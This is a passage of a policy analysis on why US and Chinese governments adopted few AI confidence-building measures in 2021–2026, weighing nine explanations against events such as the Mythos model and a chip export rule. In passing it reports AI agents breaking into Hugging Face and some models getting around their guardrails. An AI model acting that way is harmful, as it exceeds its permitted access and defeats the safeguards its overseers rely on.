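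- CNAS ran an exercise to test Shugart's measures in an imaginary US–China crisis. It suggested that the measures might do little once a crisis was fully under way.
- CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, rehearsed an AI security incident with government and company experts in June 2024.
- The A Coruña text on military AI encourages joint exercises, but neither the United States nor China has endorsed it.

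Allies may well have rehearsed an AI crisis privately. They already run large cyber exercises together and could add an AI incident to one without a new agreement.

Unofficial dialogues have gone further than exercises. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began talks on AI and national security in 2019 and later worked on a shared glossary. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines that was more specific than any summit text China had joined. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

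Horowitz and Scharre hoped that some participants in such dialogues would later enter government and bring what they had learned with them. These talks could give the official US–China dialogue definitions and scenarios to work from, but they count only as preparation until officials use that material.

### Observing and verifying AI development

Suppose China declares that no company on its territory has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's law. An American analyst could use satellite images and electricity use to estimate how many chips a Chinese data centre holds. The most that it could have done is:

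operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

A data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of capacity. On these illustrative figures, it would pass the threshold in about a month. The estimate shows only what the company could have trained, because the chips might have spent those months answering customers' questions with an older model.

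Checking what AI chips were used for requires access to them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the snapshots. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on chips unknown to inspectors. No two governments are publicly known to have tried this. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice called for more research on verification, which suggests that they didn't consider the methods ready.

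Shoker and colleagues explain that most proposals concentrate on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. But they doubt that hardware controls would be enough to prevent misuse, since better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs and anyone can adapt an openly available model. Participants in their workshop suggested offering access to shared data and testing facilities as a reward to states that accept monitoring, but recognized that this would hardly tempt the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

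China has its own objections to inspection. According to CNAS, Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side and that trust should come before it, whereas Western governments more often see these measures as a way to build trust. China also prefers inspections under a multilateral agreement.

Simpler forms of observation need no new method. A navy could invite foreign officers to watch it test an uncrewed vessel, much as European armies invited observers to their exercises in the 1980s. Another 2014 memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, could provide a starting point. It set up a voluntary mechanism for the two militaries, which, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, covers the observation of military exercises and activities.

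American tests of downloadable Chinese models are a kind of observation, but China didn't invite them, and testing a finished model reveals little about what its developer is building next.

### How firm the finding is

To confirm that the United States and China have no such arrangements, someone would have to search the record from January 2021, when Horowitz and Scharre published their proposal, to early December 2026. The most useful documents would be:

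- both governments' accounts of each presidential meeting and of the AI talks
- readouts from the two defence ministries, especially on their working group for encounters at sea, and any annex to the 2014 memoranda
- the current text of CUES and papers from the naval symposium's working groups
- the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military, which also covers contacts between the two forces
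- the US State Department's published list of international agreements, which has included some non-binding ones since September 2023

The State Department's list has a large gap because the law exempts non-binding arrangements that the Pentagon makes under its own authority. The US Navy could therefore agree on rules for drones with another navy without the text appearing on the list.

The evidence that there was no encounter agreement is stronger for the earlier years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after the Lima meeting of November 2024, still discusses such an agreement as something governments could do. The evidence is weaker for late 2026, when the two militaries were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. A clause on uncrewed vessels in either that memorandum or the 2024 version of CUES would overturn the finding. Overturning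 the finding on exercises or inspections would require a dated readout showing that officials from both governments took part.

### Grades

| Measure | United States and China | Other governments | Was a method missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters | Discussed, from January 2024 | Discussed, in the same naval forum | No, for steering and signals |
| Markings | Not taken up | Not taken up | Yes, for levels of autonomy |
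| Off-limits areas | Not taken up | Not taken up | No, for craft that others can detect |
| Table-top exercises | Not taken up | Stated, from February 2026 | No |
| Observation and verification | Not taken up | Discussed, in February 2026 | Yes, for AI training; no, for visits |

"Discussed" is a generous grade for the rules for encounters. It is based on a press report about a preparatory meeting of a forum both countries belong to, and the meeting discussed only whether to create a working group. Markings and off-limits areas received the same grade in the list of thirteen.

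The grades for other governments' exercises and observation are based on the A Coruña text. The text encourages exercises, which is a weak but public commitment, but it promises only to explore visits, so observation is graded "discussed".

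## Why most proposals were not taken up

Missing technology explains only a few of the cases in which governments did not adopt a proposal. Navies, for example, could agree on rules for drones without inventing anything. Officials and analysts have suggested at least nine other reasons, including Chinese suspicion and American elections. Almost any explanation fits a list of things that didn't happen, so it is better to test each one against what else we would expect to see if it were true.

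The United States and China agreed to talk in 2023, let the talks lapse, and returned to them in 2026, so factors that stayed the same throughout can't fully explain why most proposals were not taken up. An explanation should also account for why the two governments accepted joint statements and promises but didn't exchange data, models or inspectors, and why the allied institutes did exchange tests.

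### What Mythos changed in Washington

The spring of 2026 is the closest thing to an experiment on why governments ignored the proposals. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping remained in power and their countries remained rivals, but in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. If governments had ignored the proposals because they didn't believe in the danger, a frightening demonstration should have changed their behaviour. In Washington it seems to have done so within about five weeks. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* gives several of the early dates, and Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) covers the June order.

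| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March | The White House publishes a framework for AI legislation that leaves companies largely free |
| Late March | David Sacks, the White House adviser who championed deregulation, leaves his post |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| 10 April | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair call in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks |
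| 17 April | Administration officials meet Anthropic's chief executive |
| 6 May | Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, says new models should go through a safety process like a new drug's |
| 10 May | A senior official says the White House wants a channel with China on AI |
| 2 June | Trump issues an order that sets up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release |

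Jake Sullivan had found the incoming Trump team uninterested in AI talks, but in May he told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". A senior official said on 10 May that the channel's form and level of formality were still undecided.

Mythos also made AI risk part of the Treasury secretary's job. Bessent's department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix their software flaws, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Attacks on banks' computers were a daily problem for a Treasury secretary in a way that losing control of an AI system had never been. Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials discussed the new testing plans more as a matter of immediate national security than of humanity's survival. That fits the protocol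 against misuse that Bessent proposed to China in May.

Other causes are possible. Sacks left so soon before Mythos that the timing can't distinguish the effects of the two events. According to Tech Brew, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who took over his role, were reputed to be more security-minded. Klare also cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and evidence that some models had got around their guardrails. GZERO Media points to voters' worries about jobs and energy prices in an election year.

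The dispute and the polls better explain new rules at home than an approach to Beijing, since a warning line to China would do nothing for voters who fear for their jobs. Officials also told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos had prompted the discussions. Mythos therefore seems to be the best-supported cause of the approach, though the idea would probably have met more resistance if Sacks had been in office.

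The change had clear limits. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the administration delayed the June order and softened an earlier draft. Later that month, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026). In November, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times. So fear of powerful models gave officials a reason both to talk to China and to try to stay ahead of it.

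Fear can't explain why the incident channel still had no published rules in early December. Officials had more to worry about in September than in April, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. Much as with a single warning, a government has reason to adopt a measure when

*p* × *D* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a crisis, *D* is the damage it would do, *r* is the share of that damage the measure would prevent, and *c* is what the government gives up by adopting it. Mythos raised the leaders' estimates of *p* and *D* for hacking, but it did nothing to lower *c*. One would then expect governments to agree first on measures that cost them almost nothing, such as promising a channel, and to hesitate over the ones that require them to disclose something.

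The same inequality may explain why Mythos didn't lead to rules for encounters at sea. A model that can hack a bank gives navies no new reason to worry about uncrewed ships, so *r* is close to zero for those rules. By contrast, the American and Soviet navies signed their agreement after years of collisions. Nobody can measure *c*, so the inequality helps organise the evidence but doesn't prove anything.

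### Suspicion in both capitals

Sullivan thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives much the same account from the Chinese side in *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times report carried by News Times. Jiang has taken part in many discussions with American scholars and favours continuing them. But many of his colleagues, especially those who work on security and defence, think the safety talks are meant to slow China down. They point out that Trump was loosening the rules for American companies at the time.

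This explanation is more credible because Sullivan and Jiang agree on it. If American deregulation was feeding the distrust, the American turn towards testing in May and June should have reduced it, but Chinese commentary from July shows little sign of that. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, who expected the September summit to produce only "toothless" clauses on risk. He thought Washington wanted global AI rules that would lock other countries into a permanent disadvantage. This is weak evidence because Chen doesn't speak for the government and the American change was mild.

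The Chinese government still agreed to the incident channel two months later, and in 2024 it had accepted an American idea on nuclear launches. Suspicion evidently didn't stop China from agreeing to measures, but it may have affected which ones, since China has accepted nothing in these talks that limits its companies or lets Americans inspect them. However, a less suspicious government might refuse inspections too.

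Chinese suspicion does not explain why the United States declined some measures. The Trump administration itself decided to drop the second round of AI talks, stay out of the Paris statement and skip the UN consultations on military AI.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many people in the American AI community can't believe China isn't pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Some wonder whether China's emphasis on practical applications hides a secret programme. Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer sees the arrival of the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 as a turning point. He told the New York Times that the US government had until then been relaxed about including China in safety discussions, partly because it was confident of its lead.

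Being seen to cooperate with China also exposed politicians to criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together at a public forum in Washington, Bessent complained that he was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". By mid-May, Bessent himself was announcing talks with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought the most useful result of the Beijing summit might be a signal that such cooperation was acceptable.

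### A chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen summit

Part of the trouble at the Geneva talks was that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*). China has also complained about American export controls since those talks. A strong version of the export-control explanation is that the two governments can't make progress on AI safety while the United States restricts chip exports to China.

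The US chip export controls began in October 2022, so they were already in force when China joined the Bletchley Declaration, agreed to the first talks, accepted the nuclear sentence in Lima and agreed to the incident channel. They were stricter in some years than in others but stayed in force throughout, so they do not easily explain why cooperation stopped and started. India and Pakistan have no known AI measure between them, even though neither controls the other's supply of chips.

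On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the rule's expected starting date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a company headquartered in China with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, while leading developers train their models on many thousands. The rule also covers middlemen who train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For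 Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The US restriction on China's remote access to AI chips was a serious one. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If export controls really prevented cooperation on every other subject, China could have been expected to call off the AI talks, or at least threaten to.

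China reacted angrily but did neither in public. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. As Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports the statement, the ministry also asked for consultation and cooperation and didn't mention the AI dialogue.

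Two days after these statements, Xi called in Shenzhen for joint work on AI safety. The military talks on encounters at sea also went ahead that week. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the officers reviewed a year of compliance with their existing rules and chose topics for 2027.

The strong version of the explanation therefore looks wrong, but disputes over chips may still use up the time and goodwill that officials need to settle details. Bloomberg warned that week, in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, published by The Straits Times, that the chip dispute might affect the separate AI session due in November. There is no public record of that session. A delay over chips would explain this, but so would a crowded calendar or a slow announcement.

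Xi had other reasons to be friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China badly needed to stop further controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option". On this reading, Xi's warm words about AI safety were part of the effort to get better treatment on chips. He gave up little by saying them, and they don't show that Chinese officials would have settled the channel's rules that week.

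### The leader and the follower

According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thinks competition complicates any talks because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States doesn't want to share or slow down, and China doesn't want to accept a limit before it catches up.

Some of the evidence suggests that the US and China are willing to accept measures that don't affect their competition in AI, but giving notice of an unreleased model or allowing inspection of a training run would affect it. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent defended the Shenzhen understanding on military AI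 by saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

The size of the American lead is a poor guide to whether the two governments talk, however. The United States agreed to talks in 2023, when it was confident of its lead, and lost interest in 2025, after DeepSeek had narrowed that lead. It became interested again in 2026, when it led in language models by about seven months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited by GZERO Media. Bessent said in May that there would be no discussions on AI if China were leading. He seems to have thought that the United States could gain from talks because its lead put it in the best position to set the rules.

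Evidence about China, the follower, is also mixed. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some had said they might never catch up. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would have more reason to want limits on the United States, and the Americans would have less reason to offer such limits.

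The main problem with attributing this to the AI race is that governments also didn't adopt rules for encounters between drones, which wouldn't slow any AI developer down. Neither government would fall behind by holding a joint exercise.

### Secrets, companies and missing definitions

Fear of revealing too much best explains which measures governments chose. Between the United States and China, the less a measure would reveal, the further it has generally advanced. A joint sentence reveals almost nothing, and the two governments have agreed on several. Sharing test methods would reveal a little, and Bessent has only proposed it. Joint red teaming could show each side how to break the other's models, and neither government has publicly raised it with the other. The allied institutes fit the pattern too, since they share methods widely but are more guarded with their tests for dangerous knowledge.

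Secrecy only partly explains why most proposals were not taken up, since a joint US–China test of a public model would reveal no secrets. Singer thinks the two countries could also discuss how to organise red teams, as long as neither explains how it gets a model to disclose sensitive data or shares specialised knowledge in fields like biology. Public work in the two countries already overlaps. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said their results resembled his company's.

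Governments may also have held back because companies own the models, but the evidence for this is mixed. If ownership were the obstacle, one would expect faster progress on things that governments own, such as nuclear weapons and warships. The promise on nuclear launches fits this explanation, but the lack of rules for uncrewed warships does not. Company ownership also did not stop the allied institutes from testing models.

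Company ownership is a bigger obstacle for incident sharing, because governments can't report incidents they don't know about. When Mythos came out, even CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, had no access to it, according to GZERO Media. CAISI, the American testing institute, relies on companies' cooperation and has a small budget. Goldman reports that Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it. Companies can also shape the rules. CSIS sees the delay and softening of the June order as further evidence of how much influence technology executives have over the White House.

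The lack of agreed definitions is real but probably gets too much blame. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times that participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks never agreed on what "loss of control" means. American scholars tend to worry about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, while Chinese researchers and officials more often mention social stability and state security. Ding argues that cooperating on a strategic technology is already hard, and that disagreeing about the problem makes it harder.

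Yet neither the Lima statement nor the promise of an incident channel included definitions. Vague wording seems to make a first agreement easier to reach but the next step harder to take. Officials who wanted definitions could also have started with those of the OECD and the UN's scientific panel.

### Elections and unread catalogs

The change of US government partly explains why there was little activity on the AI talks with China or the Political Declaration on military AI after Trump returned to office. But the talks had already stalled under Biden, and the Trump administration took the subject up again in 2026 without another change of government.

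Elsewhere, new leaders often kept the measures they inherited. Britain kept its AI institute after the government changed in July 2024, and South Korea went on sponsoring the UN resolution on military AI after its president changed in June 2025. The problem seems to lie more with measures that depend on one American office to convene everybody than with elections in general.

The new US Congress will be another test when it takes office in January 2027. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that the midterm elections wouldn't automatically change Beijing's approach, though hearings and investigations could complicate American policy. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls.

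The last of the nine explanations is that officials never used the catalogs. No official text on these measures is publicly known to cite one. Wider readership might have improved the details of the incident channel, but it probably wouldn't have produced many more agreements, because even the better-known ideas had mixed results. Before the Beijing summit, participants in unofficial US–China dialogues had suggested an emergency hotline and shared tests for biological dangers. The governments later promised the hotline but haven't agreed on the tests. Officials could also hardly have missed the idea of table-top exercises, which armies hold all the time.

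### Were governments right to decline?

Some people think that governments had good reasons not to adopt many of these proposals. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among American policymakers. He said they believed that the winner of the AI race would take everything, so slowing down could be the worst outcome.

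A more specific worry is that China would use talks to gain time and concessions. The Los Angeles Times gives two precedents, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cyber negotiations, both of which Washington now believes put American companies at a disadvantage. Remler doesn't reject talks, but he wants American officials to keep their expectations realistic and tie them to the national interest. Singer supports a narrow dialogue but would refuse any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety.

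The cyber example is less clear than critics suggest. After Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets through hacking, the security company FireEye found fewer Chinese break-ins, though the decline had begun before the agreement. American companies may have benefited, at least for a while.

Diplomacy may also have slowed a security measure in 2026. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That concern was about the whole relationship, however, and the AI talks were only a small part of it. The administration then issued the broader chip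 rule on the day Trump left for Asia, so the coming summit did not cause further delay.

Another concern is that these measures could help rivals gather intelligence. A team that watches a rival test a model learns what the rival looks for, and a detailed incident report can reveal a weakness. The concern has some basis, because in April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale", though it didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving this. Singer proposes keeping the exchange narrow and involving the AI companies, which are best placed to notice when an official is about to reveal something sensitive.

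Chinese critics make a similar argument, except that they see exchanges as favoring the United States. A Global Times commentary in July, quoted by Asia Times, argued that Washington had given up on a quick victory and wanted to prolong its lead for as long as possible. An exchange that helps China catch up doesn't also help the United States pull away, so the two sides' critics can't both be right about who gains ground. But an exchange might still leave both countries safer, which is easy to forget when looking only at the race.

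The two governments have the strongest reasons to decline exchanges of dangerous data, joint attacks on unreleased models and any bargain over chips. They have only weak reasons for not naming an office to answer the incident channel, or for not agreeing on how an uncrewed ship should signal a fault, because neither government would fall behind by doing these things and a spy would learn very little from them.

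### Weighing the explanations

Perceived danger best explains when the United States and China acted, and fear of revealing too much best explains what they were willing to accept. Suspicion and export controls seem to have slowed the work without preventing it. None of the nine explanations explains well why the two governments have not adopted exercises or encounter rules. The most likely reason is that no accident has yet frightened both governments, and no senior official on either side has had to deal with one.

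| Explanation | What one would expect if it were true | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China sees American proposals as a trap | China refuses American ideas whoever is president | Sullivan and Jiang agree on it; Chinese commentary in July 2026 | China accepted the Lima sentence and the incident channel; the US declined measures too |
| Export controls taint everything | New controls stop talks on AI safety | Geneva turned to chips; no public record of the November session | Xi still called for joint work three days after the chip rule |
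| The leader won't share and the follower won't stop | Only measures that leave the race alone succeed | Trump's reluctance about guardrails; no inspections | No encounter rules or exercises, which leave the race alone |
| Governments didn't believe the danger | A frightening event changes policy | Washington sought a channel weeks after Mythos | The channel still has no published rules |
| Companies hold the models | Faster progress on things that governments own | OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | No rules for uncrewed warships; allies tested company models |
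| Key terms are undefined | No agreement until definitions exist | No common meaning for "loss of control"; no threshold for the channel | Lima and the channel came without definitions |
| Openness would reveal capabilities | The most revealing measures do worst | No joint red teaming between rivals; allies share more | No US–China test even on public models |
| Changes of government break continuity | Measures lapse after elections | The AI talks and the Political Declaration after January 2025 | The same administration returned to talks in 2026; Britain kept its institute |
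| Officials never used the catalogs | Well-known ideas do better than obscure ones | No official text is known to cite a catalog | Exercises are familiar to every army, and rivals still haven't held one on AI |
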